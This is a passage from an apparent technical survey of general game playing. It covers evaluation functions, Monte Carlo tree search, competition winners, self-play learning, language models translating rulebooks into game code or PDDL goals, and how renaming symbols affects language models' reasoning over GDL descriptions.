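- Control, $C$: how many more moves the player has than its opponents, from −1 to 1.
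- Termination, $T$: the probability that the game is over.

A program can collect expressions from the game's rules and turn each into candidate features. It can count the ways an expression is true (for example, the number of black kings), measure a distance, or calculate what fraction of a compound condition holds. In Connect Four, where four in a row wins, three in a row gives 0.75.

The program keeps the features that are stable, meaning they change little from one move to the next compared with how much they vary over the whole game. It then tests whether each one affects the payoff by taking two copies of a position that differ only in that feature, computing the goal score of each as if the game had ended there, and comparing the scores.

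The value of a position is the expected result of a lottery:

$$v = T P + (1-T)\big[S_C(50+50C) + S_P P\big]$$

The weights $S_C$ and $S_P$ add up to 1 and depend on how stable control and payoff are. In cylinder checkers, where the score depends on the final difference in pieces, ten minutes of analysis gave a payoff of 50 plus 10 for each extra piece, with $S_P = 0.341$ and $S_C = 0.659$. Suppose Red is two ordinary pieces ahead with 30 steps left. The payoff is 70, but the formula gives Red only about 60, because most of the weight is on control, or having more moves, and Red's advantage there is small.

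For chess, the program found no stable feature that affected the payoff, so its evaluation function was based on control alone. The function ranked queens highest, then rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, which is close to the order in chess books. It contained nothing about checkmate, but the search still scored a checkmate correctly whenever it reached one. In Othello, the function gave weight to corners and edges, which good players also value, but it weighted one corner more than four times as heavily as another. The four corners are equivalent by symmetry, so the difference presumably arose by chance from the positions the program had sampled.

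Clune tested these functions against a more literal use of the goal rule, which he calls early payoff. It gives each unfinished position the score that the goal rule would award if the game stopped there. Both players used the same search. Their average scores, from the widest gap to the narrowest, were:

| Game | Clune's model | Early payoff | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Racetrack Corridor | 100 | 10 | 90 |
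| Othello | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| Cylinder checkers | 59 | 41 | 18 |
| Chinese checkers (six players) | 42 | 30 | 12 |

The early payoff player interpreted the goal correctly but lost most games badly. It came closest to winning in cylinder checkers and Chinese checkers. In cylinder checkers, this is because being ahead in pieces halfway through is a fair guide to being ahead at the end. In Othello, by contrast, a player who takes as many discs as possible throughout the game usually does badly.

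### When getting closer makes things worse

Measures of nearness to the goal can go wrong even in tic-tac-toe. Two Xs and a blank are a threat, while two Xs and an O are worthless to X. The simplified Fluxplayer function gives both lines 0.081, because in both cases exactly one condition is unmet. Michulke and Schiffel's distances separate them. No path in their graph leads from an O on a square to an X on it, so the blocked line gets 0. (The full Fluxplayer had a special method for detecting unreachable facts.)

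In Yavalath, where four in a line wins but three in a line loses, partial progress can lose the game. On a line of four squares, a player with marks on the first, second and fourth is threatening to win, while a player with marks on the first three has just lost. The same fuzzy arithmetic, applied to the winning condition alone, scores both lines at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.073. Even a one-move search would catch this particular mistake, but the evaluation would still steer the program towards lines of three.

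Michulke and Schiffel found a subtler case in a reversed version of Breakthrough, a game in which players race pawns across a chessboard and the first to reach the far side wins. In the reversed version, the first to get there loses. Their program correctly tried to keep its pawns far from the other side, as measured by the smallest number of moves needed to get there. But losing its most advanced pawns increased that distance, so the program would let the opponent capture them. With fewer pawns, it had fewer moves to spare and soon had to advance the rest towards defeat. The version with more accurate distances played worse than the older version. Neither measured how long the program could put off reaching the far side, which is what a player needs to know in this game.

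Cluneplayer had a similar problem in the final of the 2006 competition. The game was a variant of checkers with forced captures. Genesereth and Björnsson recount that Cluneplayer put a heavy weight on limiting its opponent's moves, and the best way it found to do this was to sacrifice its own pieces, mostly without being able to recapture.

These programs could score every final position correctly, so they hadn't misread the objective in the sense defined earlier. Their estimates went wrong in the positions before the end, so a spectator at that final might have thought that Cluneplayer had the objective backwards. Björnsson and Finnsson (2009) warn in *CADIAPLAYER* that a faulty evaluation function can end up "causing the agent to strive for the wrong objectives".

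### Playing to the end at random

CadiaPlayer, written by Björnsson and Finnsson at Reykjavik University, used Monte Carlo tree search instead of evaluation functions. This method had recently made programs much stronger at Go. A 1987 paper, *A Model of Two-Player Evaluation Functions*, had already proposed the underlying idea of judging a position by the average result of random play from it, and found that a sample of such games produced reasonable moves.

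While its clock runs, CadiaPlayer repeats the following steps:

1. Starting from the current position, it moves through a tree of positions that it has already stored, choosing a move for every player by a formula given below.
2. When it leaves the tree, it stores the first new position.
3. It plays on from there to a terminal state. In the basic version all these moves are random.
4. It gets each player's score from the rule interpreter and updates the average for every stored move along the way.

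When time is nearly up, the program plays the move with the highest average. Each player has its own set of averages, because in GGP one player's gain needn't be another's loss.

The formula in the first step, called UCT, balances moves that have done well against moves that the program has hardly tried. In position $s$ it selects the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

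where $Q(s,a)$ is the average score after the move, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the position and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the program has tried the move there. Moves that it has never tried come first. Björnsson and Finnsson set $C$ to 40. Suppose one move has averaged 60 points over 90 tries and another has averaged 50 over 10. The first gets 60 + 9 = 69 and the second 50 + 27 = 77, so the program tries the second again. If that move keeps scoring 50, its bonus shrinks and the program goes back to the first.

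CadiaPlayer uses the goal rule only in the last step, to get scores. It could play exactly as before if the goal rules were replaced with a program that returned the correct scores but hid how it computed them. Fluxplayer could not, because it needs the goal formula to build its evaluation. Two descriptions with the same moves and final scores therefore give CadiaPlayer the same problem, however the goal is written, apart from differences in how fast the interpreter can process them. CadiaPlayer can also handle swapped wins and losses, because its averages change along with the scores.

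The method overrates moves that only one reply can refute. Björnsson and Finnsson give an example from Breakthrough in which Black can push a pawn to within two steps of winning. White can capture it at once, and every other reply loses. If White has 20 legal moves, a random reply will be the capture one time in 20, so the push looks excellent. The program gradually finds the capture inside the stored tree, but it keeps making the same mistake in the random part of each game, where it stores nothing.

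To reduce this problem, CadiaPlayer recorded each move's average result across all positions and chose moves with good records more often in the random part. This version won 89% of its games against the basic one at Breakthrough, but only 49% at Connect Four, where few moves are good across most positions.

Random play also works badly in games that can go on for a long time, such as some chess-like ones, because each simulated game takes too long. Björnsson and Finnsson call the method "helpless" in large puzzles, where almost every random sequence of moves fails.

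### What the competitions measured

The winners were:

| Year | Program | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Cluneplayer | James Clune |
| 2006 | Fluxplayer | Stephan Schiffel, Michael Thielscher |
| 2007, 2008 | CadiaPlayer | Yngvi Björnsson, Hilmar Finnsson |
| 2009, 2010 | Ary | Jean Méhat, Tristan Cazenave |
| 2011 | TurboTurtle | Sam Schreiber |
| 2012 | CadiaPlayer | Yngvi Björnsson, Hilmar Finnsson |
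| 2013 | TurboTurtle | Sam Schreiber |
| 2014 | Sancho | Steve Draper, Andrew Rose |
| 2015 | Galvanise | Richard Emslie |
| 2016 | WoodStock | Éric Piette |

Lecture slides from Warsaw University of Technology (2011) list minimax with an evaluation function as the winning method in 2005 and 2006, and UCT from 2007 to 2010. Genesereth and Björnsson report that almost every program used some version of Monte Carlo tree search by 2013, and they call its arrival the most significant improvement in the field. In the second half of the 2007 preliminaries, CadiaPlayer took over 85% of the available points, while its closest rivals all took well under 70%. It also beat a human opponent, Chris Welty, in 2012.

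A program that did not analyze the goal formula replaced the programs that analyzed it most closely as champion. The list of champions is weak evidence by itself, since the finals consisted of a handful of games and the programs also differed in engineering and computing power. Cluneplayer, which used more elaborate analysis, kept finishing second up to 2008, but by then it could also switch to Monte Carlo search.

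Björnsson and Finnsson's own experiments are better controlled because they matched versions of CadiaPlayer that shared the same software and rule interpreter. Over eight games, the basic UCT player won 77% to 93% of its matches against one that simply averaged the results of random games. In a separate test on four games, a player with twice as much time as an identical opponent won 63% to 78% of its matches. All these players scored finished games in the same way, so differences in how they interpreted the goal rule can't explain the gaps.

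This suggests that the competitions mostly measured search. An exact interpreter let every entrant recognise a win easily, so the contest couldn't rank them by that ability. A faster interpreter helped mainly by allowing more search in the same time. Genesereth and Björnsson note that compiling a game description into a more efficient program can make it run orders of magnitude faster.

Search alone wasn't always enough. Michulke, Schiffel and Thielscher describe Monte Carlo methods as a "selective blind search" and see the harder task as working out from the rules what to look for. That should help most in large puzzles and slow games, where random play rarely reaches an informative ending. Some games also have a structure that a program can exploit if it detects it. Hodgepodge, for instance, combines several independent games, and a program that treats them as one has to consider every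 combination of their moves. Genesereth and Björnsson wrote in 2013 that researchers had published algorithms for detecting such structure but that nobody had yet used them effectively in competition. These skills involve a kind of understanding of the rules, but it concerns how to reach the goal rather than what the goal is.

### Learning from self-play

A program can also learn its evaluation function by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. But AlphaZero's designers prepared its neural network by hand for each game. Goldwaser and Thielscher (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Game Playing*, extended the approach to games written in GDL, with competitive results. Their system builds the network automatically from the game description and isn't limited to games with two opposing players.

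In this kind of self-play, the network estimates the final scores from a given position and which moves are promising. A tree search uses those estimates to choose moves. When a game ends, the rule interpreter supplies the actual scores, and training brings the network's estimates closer to them. After many games, the network can quickly judge an unfinished position, which Fluxplayer and Cluneplayer tried to do with formulas derived from the rules.

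The network never processes the goal rule itself. It learns what the rule rewards from the scores of finished games, so changing the goal does not affect its estimates until it is retrained. CadiaPlayer, by contrast, uses the new scores starting with its first simulated game. In *Knowledge Transfer for Deep Reinforcement Agents in General Game Playing*, McEwan and Thielscher study how to give such systems a head start on new variants of a game by reusing what they have already learned. This could help when the board or the pieces change slightly. But if the variant reverses the goal, a network that keeps its old estimates will start by favoring the positions it should avoid, even though the interpreter scores every finished game correctly.

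## Turning ordinary-language rules into a formal goal

The programs described so far never had to work out what counts as winning, because someone had already written the goal in a formal language. People usually learn games from ordinary prose and fill its gaps from experience. A program that starts from the same prose has to fill the gaps too, and it can end up with a different goal.

### What informal rules leave open

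"Three in a row wins" doesn't specify whether diagonals count, whether the three marks must be next to each other, or whether a line of four also wins. The last question matters in gomoku, where players try to get five in a row, because six in a row wins under only some versions of the rules. These questions rarely come up with tic-tac-toe because nearly everyone has seen the game.

Rulebooks also often leave out what happens in a tie. If the player with the most cards wins, two players with equal piles might share the win, draw, or play another round. Some rulebooks define one game in terms of another ("as in draughts, but the first player to lose every piece wins"), which works only if the reader has the right version in mind. A king moves one square at a time in English draughts and any distance in the international game. Few rulebooks state that a draw is better than a loss, since players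 take that for granted.

Designers can miss gaps in their own rulebooks. *GENSTRAT* (2026) reports that when researchers had a model rebuild games from the rulebooks alone, one of the problems they found was an undefined "top card". Language models can also fill a gap without warning. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026), models applied common-sense rules that were missing from a game's description.

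### One paragraph, two goals

Here is a made-up rulebook paragraph for a game with two players and 20 cards:

> Collect as many cards as you can. When the pile runs out, the player with the most cards wins.

Someone who relies on the second sentence might write these goal rules in GDL:

```
goal(P,100) :- true(cards(P,N)), true(cards(Q,M)), more(N,M).
goal(P,50)  :- true(cards(P,N)), true(cards(Q,N)), distinct(P,Q).
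goal(P,0)   :- true(cards(P,N)), true(cards(Q,M)), more(M,N).
```

Someone who relies on the first sentence might write this instead:

```
goal(P,S)   :- true(cards(P,N)), worth(N,S).
```

Here `cards(P,N)` means player P has N cards, `more` compares two numbers, and `worth` gives five points for each card, so all 20 are worth 100. The rule for 50 points is invented, because the paragraph doesn't mention ties.

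The two goals can call for different moves. Suppose a player can finish 11–9 ahead by playing safe, or can gamble on an even chance of finishing 16–4 ahead or 8–12 behind. If only winning counts, playing safe is worth 100 and the gamble averages 50. If every card counts, playing safe is worth 55 and the gamble averages 60. Most people would choose the goal that counts only winning, because by convention the margin doesn't matter. Two friends playing for a penny a card would choose the one that counts every card.

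### Agents that read manuals

Before language models could write usable code, researchers mostly trained agents to use text directly, without translating it into formal rules. *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (2014) describes a player that Branavan, Silver and Barzilay built in 2011 and 2012 for the strategy game Civilization II. The player had the game's official 2,083-sentence manual. Before each move, it ran 500 simulations on copies of Freeciv, an open-source version of the game, and learned from the results which sentences were relevant to its position and which moves those sentences favoured. It won more than 65% of its games against the built-in opponent, 34 percentage points more than a version that did not use the manual.

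That manual gave advice on strategy, while the game software provided the score the player was trying to raise. Misreading the manual could therefore lead the player to make bad moves but not to pursue the wrong goal.

Later environments put part of the goal into the text. In RTFM ("Read to Fight Monsters"; Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2020), the agent has to defeat a particular team of monsters. A separate document lists which monsters belong to which team and which weapons work against them, and these facts change from game to game. An agent that first practised on simpler versions could win games with combinations it had never met. In Messenger (Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan, 2021), the agent has to collect a message and deliver it while avoiding an enemy. Descriptions in varied English identify who plays which part, but the agent has to learn which words refer to which symbols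 on the screen. The best agent won only about 10% of games at the hardest stage.

Both kinds of agent learned from rewards over many games, and whatever they learned about the goal was stored in a neural network. Translating the rules into code, by contrast, produces a goal that people can read and run.

### Code World Models

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues use a language model to write a game's rules as a Python program, then use a search algorithm to choose the moves. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

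The language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the rules in English and records of five complete games between players who move at random. The records include the position, the legal moves and the rewards at each step. The model then writes a program whose main functions closely match the keywords of GDL:

| Python function | What it returns | GDL keyword |
|---|---|---|
| `apply_action` | the position after a move | `next` |
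| `get_legal_actions` | the legal moves | `legal` |
| `get_current_player` | whose turn it is, or −4 if the game is over | `terminal` |
| `get_rewards` | each player's score | `goal` |
| `get_observations` | what each player can see | `sees` (in GDL-II) |

For tic-tac-toe, the program that Gemini wrote lists the eight winning lines, looks for one with three identical marks, and gives the winner 1 and the loser −1.

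Tests drive the corrections:

1. Software turns each step of the sample games into a test. Given the same position and move, the program must produce the same next position, legal moves, observations and rewards as the record.
2. When a test fails, the model receives the error message along with the program and writes a new version.
3. This continues until a version passes every test or the model has used up its budget of 500 attempts.

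In the more successful of two methods, the system keeps many versions and chooses which to repair next, favouring those that pass many tests and those it has rarely tried to repair.

A Monte Carlo tree search uses the finished program to choose moves, running 1,000 simulations before each one. In games with hidden cards, the language model also writes a function that reconstructs a possible history from what one player has seen, so that the search can start from plausible guesses. The language model never chooses a move, but if it has written the wrong goal into the code, the search will optimize for that goal.

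The researchers tested the system on ten games, four of which they invented so that the model could not have seen them before. One of these is tic-tac-toe on a 6×6 board, where a player needs four in a row to win, and another is a 5×5 chess variant with unfamiliar pieces. In Quadranto, two players who can't see each other's exact positions try to catch each other on a grid. Hand of War is a card game in which the higher card captures the lower.

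The table shows how many steps of unseen games the programs predicted correctly, and how the system did against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly. Paired results are for the system playing first and playing second.

| Game | Steps correct | Result against Gemini | Games Gemini forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | won 5% and 0%, drew the rest | 0%, 0% |
| Connect Four | 100% | won 100% and 100% | 2%, 1% |
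| Backgammon | 99.9% | won 100% and 100% | 100%, 100% |
| 6×6 tic-tac-toe (new) | 100% | won 89% and 93% | 0%, 0% |
| 5×5 chess variant (new) | 100% | won 100% and 100% | 92%, 97% |
| Quadranto (new) | 100% | won 91% and 75% | 16%, 0% |
| Hand of War (new) | 98.1% | won 35% and 33% | 16%, 0% |
| Bargaining | 98.3% | 8.9 points to 3.3, and 8.8 to 4.7 | 0%, 1% |
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | −0.03 and +1.55 units a game | 0%, 0% |
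| Gin rummy | 74.6% | +121 and +123 points a game | 99%, 100% |

Lehrach and colleagues conclude that their system matched or beat Gemini in nine of the ten games, all except Hand of War. But a player forfeited if it attempted an illegal move, and the referee didn't list the legal ones. The wins at backgammon, gin rummy and the chess variant therefore mostly show that Gemini couldn't keep its moves legal. The 6×6 game is better evidence of stronger play, because Gemini never forfeited and still lost about nine in ten matches.

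The best test of the translation alone is play against an opponent that used the same kind of search on the true game code. In tic-tac-toe every game was a draw, and in Connect Four each side did better when it went first. The researchers write that neither side clearly won at any of the five games without hidden information, but in their detailed results the system lost 92% and 93% of its backgammon games, using a program that was 99.9% accurate. At Hand of War it lost more often than it won even against a player that moved at random.

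### What the tests can miss

Each sample game ends only once, so five games give the tests five final scores to check. In tic-tac-toe, about 13% of random games are draws. About half of five-game samples therefore contain no draw, and the tests would never check what a draw is worth. A program that ignored both diagonals would pass every test about 21% of the time.

Gemini did not have this trouble with tic-tac-toe because the rule text mentions diagonals and the model already knew the game. The calculation shows that the tests would have helped little if Gemini had misread the text.

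A high accuracy figure isn't very reassuring, because every step counts equally towards it. In a 50-step game, a program could get the final score wrong every time and still be 98% accurate.

In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) built a case in which this kind of test misses a scoring rule. He took the 5×5 chess variant, in which a player wins by capturing the opposing general, and added a rule that if a game reaches 100 moves with both generals alive, the player with more pieces wins instead of the game ending in a draw. He then left this rule out of the text he gave to models from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family.

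The added rule decides about half of the games between competent players, who often reach the limit, but only 2.5% of random games. If a rule decides a fraction $r$ of random games, the chance that a sample of $N$ games never reveals it is

$$(1-r)^N$$

With $r = 0.0253$, a sample of 40 games would miss the rule 36% of the time. A sample of five, the number Lehrach and colleagues used, would miss it 88% of the time.

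Of 20 programs written from the incomplete text, nine passed every test on their 40 sample games. None of those nine sets of games included one decided by the missing rule. A search using these programs scored 34.5% against the same search using the true rules, counting draws as half a win. An even match would have given about 50%. These programs may have had other small faults, so Aguilar Martín also tested a hand-written program that lacked only the one rule. It scored 40.4%, compared with 49.5% for a program with the full rules, although it was right about at least 98% of the positions the search visited.

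When a sample did include a game decided by the rule, the tests rejected the faulty program. But the model couldn't work out from the failures what was missing, and it still left the rule out of the program after seeing 54 real examples of it in action. When the text included the rule, the model wrote a correct program on its first attempt.

The same study found no such problem in small games with complete rules. Programs that passed the tests for these games were also correct, or very nearly so, on positions from competent play. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín checked all 5,478 positions reachable in legal play and found no error that could affect a game.

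Some of the rule texts in the Code World Models study were incomplete. The one for Bargaining is a page of general negotiation advice, such as knowing when to walk away, and has nothing about scoring. Yet Gemini's program scores each player by the total value of the items they receive, and gives both zero if they fail to agree within ten turns. That goal must have come from the sample games or from the model's memory, which may include the Bargaining code available online. The text for the chess variant leaves out draws, although more than a third of the games against the search that used the true code ended in one.

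Hand of War has the same ambiguity as the made-up paragraph above. Its stated objective is to "capture as many of your opponent's cards", but its rules for ending the game give the win to whoever has more. Here the sample games do help, because they record a win, a loss or a draw, and a program that returned the number of captured cards would fail the tests.

Another way to check a program is to write tests for the game's endings. Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) do this in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* while training a small model to write game code. They have a stronger model read each game's rules and write about five scenarios, covering cases such as wins, turn limits and illegal moves, and they reward the small model according to how many its program handles correctly. These scenarios can test endings that random play rarely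 reaches. But they depend on the stronger model's reading of the rules, so they can't expose a mistake that both models make.

Checking only that code runs is a much weaker test. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that feeds compiler errors back to a model for up to 100 rounds of repair. This fixes faulty syntax, but a program with the winner and loser swapped would also compile. *Mage* (2026), which covers code for game scenes in the Unity engine, notes that a game can compile and appear on screen but never trigger its win condition. In its experiments, the share of programs that compiled tended to rise as correctness fell.

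### Writing game descriptions instead of Python

A model can also translate rules into a game description language such as Ludii, though models are less proficient in Ludii than in Python. Tanaka and Simo-Serra (2024), in *Grammar-based Game Description Generation using Large Language Models*, guide the model with Ludii's grammar. The model first selects the small part of the grammar the game needs, then writes the description. A parser keeps the valid portions and works out which symbols could come next, so the model can improve its answer step by step. This worked significantly better than using the model's output directly. *Grammar and Gameplay-aligned RL for Game Description Generation with LLMs* (2025) uses reinforcement learning and takes gameplay into account as well as grammar.

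Checking grammar can't reveal a wrong goal, because a description remains grammatical when "win" is changed to "lose". Errors were also still common. *Usando LLMs para Programar Jogos de Tabuleiro e Variações* (2025), a Brazilian study, attributes the frequent mistakes in this and other work on Ludii to the language's complex grammar and the models' unfamiliarity with it. The study has models write Python instead and gives them only a game's name and a change to its rules, so they must recall the original rules from memory, much as a rulebook can rely on the reader's knowledge of draughts.

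The same group's earlier project, *Boardwalk* (2025), gave three models the full rules of 12 board games, some obscure. Each model wrote each game in three ways, producing 108 programs, which the researchers checked by playing one or more rounds by hand. This method is good for finding a piece that moves wrongly, but it could easily miss an unusual ending.

### Translating goals for planners

Researchers in automated planning face a similar problem without an opponent. A planner is a program that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. It usually takes input in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which uses one file for the available actions and another for the starting situation and the goal. If a language model writes the second file from an English description, the planner can then search for the actions that reach the goal.

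Many researchers judged such translations by whether a planner could solve them. In *Planetarium* (2024), Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because a model can write a solvable problem that doesn't match the request. For example, if someone asks for block A on block B and the model writes a file with B on A, the planner can return a valid plan that builds the wrong tower.

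Comparing files word for word doesn't work either, for the same reason as with game descriptions. Suppose there are only two blocks, A and B. If A is on B, then B must be on the table and nothing can be on top of A. A goal that lists all three facts is therefore the same as a goal that lists only the first. Zuo and colleagues deal with this as follows:

1. They turn the starting situation and the goal into graphs, with nodes for the objects and for the facts that connect them.
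2. They add to each goal every fact that must be true whenever the goal is met.
3. They check whether some way of matching the objects makes the two graphs identical.

If the request is for any tower of three blocks, the method accepts any choice of blocks. The paper proves that the check is correct as long as both files use the same set of actions. It also gives efficient versions of the check for three standard planning domains. Its dataset pairs 145,918 descriptions with correct PDDL files.

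When OpenAI's GPT-4o was given no examples to follow, 96.1% of its files had valid syntax and 94.4% described a solvable problem, but only 24.8% were correct. About 70% of its files would therefore have led a planner to solve the wrong problem. Not all of these were misread goals, since files also failed the check if they got the starting situation wrong.

Newer models did much better on a narrower task. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, gave models the actions and a list of objects, and asked them only for the goal. The 90 goals, written informally by colleagues at their company, covered standard planning problems and video games. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic got between 92% and 96% right, based on a mix of automatic checks and an expert's judgement.

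Half of the 90 goals were impossible to express with the actions and objects provided, and the correct response was to say so. Together, the six models wrote a formal goal for an inexpressible request 18 times, twice as often as they rejected a request they could have expressed. These mistakes are worse than a refusal, because the user gets a working plan for something they didn't ask for. They were more frequent before Balyo and colleagues revised the prompt to include reasons why a goal might be impossible to express.

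*PDDLCoder* (2026) gives a model different tools for repairing faulty syntax, unsolvable problems, and solvable problems whose plans conflict with the task. It evaluates the final plan by running it in a separate simulation of the task that the model hasn't seen. This can expose a wrong goal when a plan works in the model's own version of the problem but fails in the simulation.

### Questions about real rulebooks

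Commercial board games have longer and messier rules than most of the games above. For LudoBench, Peper, Gandra and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Rules Oracles*, wrote 638 questions about pictures of games in progress. The five games range from Kingdomino, with a four-page rulebook, to Pax Renaissance, with 44 pages. The questions come in three tiers:

- Tier 1 asks what is in the picture, such as how many crowns are visible, and requires no rules.
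- Tier 2 asks the model to apply the rules to the picture, for instance to work out a player's score.
- Tier 3 asks for the best result a player can achieve over the next few moves.

Nine models, the newest of which were GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro from late 2025, answered each question with no rulebook, with its text, and with images of its pages. The averages were far below those of three student hobbyists, who could consult the full rulebook:

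| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 63% | 36% | 8% |
| Hobbyists | 97% | 89% | 82% |

These scores measure more than rule reading. A model that miscounts the pieces in a picture will get the game's score wrong even if it understands the scoring rule, and Tier 3 also requires planning.

Peper and colleagues examined GPT-4o's answers to 30 Tier 2 questions about Pax Renaissance to separate finding a rule from using it. The model identified the relevant rule in 6 cases without the rulebook, 22 with its text, and 27 with images of its pages. But only 14 of those 22 answers were correct, and only 15 of the 27. In many of the failures, the model identified the right rule but misread the board.

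Other errors concerned the scoring rule. In Kingdomino, a territory is a connected group of squares with the same terrain, and its score is the number of squares multiplied by the number of crowns. One model read the picture correctly but counted only the squares directly next to a crown. It left out two grassland squares from a territory with three crowns, so it gave the kingdom 11 points instead of 17.

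## What language models do with formal rules when the names are removed

A language model can also work directly from a formal description, without turning prose into code first. The names in the description then matter, whereas they make no difference to a rule interpreter. A reader who sees a piece called `king` and a move called `capture` expects, before applying any rules, that the king is valuable and slow and that capturing takes an enemy piece off the board. A language model may have the same expectations, because it has learned from a huge amount of text about kings.

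A model that correctly predicts where a rook can go may have applied the written rule or remembered chess. One way to find out is symbol renaming, which replaces the names in a description but leaves its structure unchanged. The game and its goal stay the same, so a model that relies only on the rules should do about equally well with either version.

### Scrambled names in the competitions

The GGP organisers had a similar concern about programmers. An entrant who knew that authors usually write `cell` for a square could have built a program that looked for that word. Game managers therefore commonly replaced the names in a description consistently with nonsense words before sending it out. They kept the GDL keywords because players needed them to read the rules.

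Thielscher (2009), in *New Trends in General Game Playing*, calls GDL "completely knowledge-free", because a symbol like `cell` gets its meaning only from the rules. He adds that descriptions are "often obfuscated" to make this clear, and shows tic-tac-toe rewritten with mostly Dutch words. In the notation used here, his rules for the end of the game are:

```
terminal :- brommer(een).
terminal :- brommer(het).
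terminal :- not keer.
```

The Dutch word `brommer` means "moped", but here it stands for a line. The words `een` and `het` ("a" and "the") stand for the marks X and O, and `keer` means that the board still has a blank square. The rule that gives X 100 points for a line would become `goal(jij,100) :- brommer(een)` under the same renaming.

### Four tasks in 35 games

Maciej Świechowski, Adam Żychowski and Jacek Mańdziuk tested how renaming affects language models in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, published in February 2026. They collected 86 GDL descriptions from public repositories and kept 35, including chess, Othello, several kinds of checkers and a Rubik's cube. To choose them, they did a trial run and took the ten games with the most facts per position, the ten that changed most from step to step, the ten easiest, the ten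 hardest, and the ten in which the best model was furthest ahead, then removed duplicates. Because they deliberately chose games at the extremes, the averages below don't describe a typical GDL game.

The four models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each prompt contained the full GDL text and one of four tasks:

1. Next position: given a position and everyone's moves, list all the facts in the position that follows.
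2. Legal moves: given a position, list every move open to each player.
3. Several moves ahead: given only the rules and a sequence of moves, list the facts in the final position. The main results are for five moves.
4. Own moves: choose five legal moves in a row and list the facts in the resulting position.

The models had to answer without any explanation, and a rule interpreter supplied the correct answers. (The ban on explanations may have hurt Llama most, since it doesn't reason privately before it answers.)

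Świechowski and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. The first measures the overlap between the correct set of facts $Y$ and the model's set $Y'$:

$$\frac{|Y\cap Y'|}{|Y\cup Y'|}$$

The second measure is the share of answers that match exactly. Suppose X has just completed a diagonal in tic-tac-toe, and a model lists the new position correctly except that it leaves the last square of the diagonal blank. Nine of its ten facts are right. The model's answer and the correct one contain eleven different facts between them, so the overlap is 9/11, or 0.82, even though the model has missed the win. Under exact match, the answer scores 0. In chess, where a position has many more facts, Llama averaged an overlap of 0.973 on the first task but got only 15% of the positions completely right.

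The average exact-match scores, with the original names, were:

| Task | Gemini Pro | Gemini Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next position | 0.956 | 0.836 | 0.806 | 0.313 |
| Legal moves | 0.839 | 0.691 | 0.711 | 0.141 |
| Five moves ahead | 0.734 | 0.591 | 0.389 | 0.133 |
| Own moves | 0.653 | 0.469 | 0.347 | 0.096 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored high on single steps, given how long some of these descriptions are. Finding every legal move was harder. In chess, its list was complete and correct only 15% of the time, though most of the moves it listed were legal.

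The third row reflects errors in deriving the starting position as well as errors that build up over a chain of moves. GPT-OSS got 81% of positions right when it received the position before the move. When it had to start from the rules, it got 35% right after one move, 39% after five and 35% after ten. The whole drop came at the first step, where it also had to derive the starting position and write it in the right form. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a mixed pattern, with its score falling from 0.863 after one move to 0.734 after five and 0.703 after ten.

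Formatting also distorted some scores, because an answer that software couldn't parse counted as zero. In a game called battlebrushes, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.90 after one move, 0.05 after two and 0.90 again after ten. The model probably hadn't lost track of the game, since its score recovered. Świechowski and colleagues report that it identified the relevant facts correctly in this game but repeatedly broke the required syntax.

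### What renaming did

The researchers prepared three renamed versions of every game. In the first, each name became a numbered placeholder, so `cell` turned into `term12`. The second used invented compounds of ordinary words, such as `openvessel`, and the third used random strings, such as `AoinIj6`. They report these results for the task of looking five moves ahead:

| Names | Gemini Pro | Gemini Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama |
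|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.734 | 0.591 | 0.389 | 0.133 |
| Placeholders | 0.583 | 0.427 | 0.083 | 0.010 |
| Dictionary words | 0.523 | 0.313 | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| Random strings | 0.643 | 0.411 | 0.079 | 0.059 |

Świechowski and colleagues call the overall decline "mild", which fits Gemini 2.5 Pro with random strings but not GPT-OSS. Gemini lost about an eighth of its score, a difference too small to be statistically significant over 35 games (p = 0.11). GPT-OSS lost nearly four fifths of its score with placeholders, and with dictionary words it got nothing right in 30 of the 35 games. Llama's scores were so low to begin with that the tests found no significant change. Almost all of its 0.059 score with random strings came from two versions of a large tic-tac-toe, on which it was perfect.

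Replacing names with dictionary words hurt all three stronger models more than replacing them with random strings. An irrelevant meaning seems to be worse than none, perhaps because the model uses it anyway. The evidence is firm only for Gemini 2.5 Flash (p = 0.003). For the other two models p is about 0.04, which is weak given six comparisons per model. The researchers also suggest that placeholders such as `term12` and `term14` are harder than random strings because they are easy to confuse. That is plausible, but the difference between placeholders and random strings wasn't significant for any model.

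Names helped more in longer sequences of moves. With placeholders instead of the original names, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.089 lower after one move and 0.181 lower after ten. A person would probably also find a long game harder to follow if every piece were called `term` plus a number.

### Silent corrections

The most interesting mistakes involved rules that weren't in the description. In a game called farmers, players buy and grow goods. The GDL text lacks two common-sense rules for carrying goods over to the next position, so when a player acquires one kind, any other kind the player already has disappears. The game is still playable. When the models had to work out the next position, they included those goods, as though the missing rules were there.

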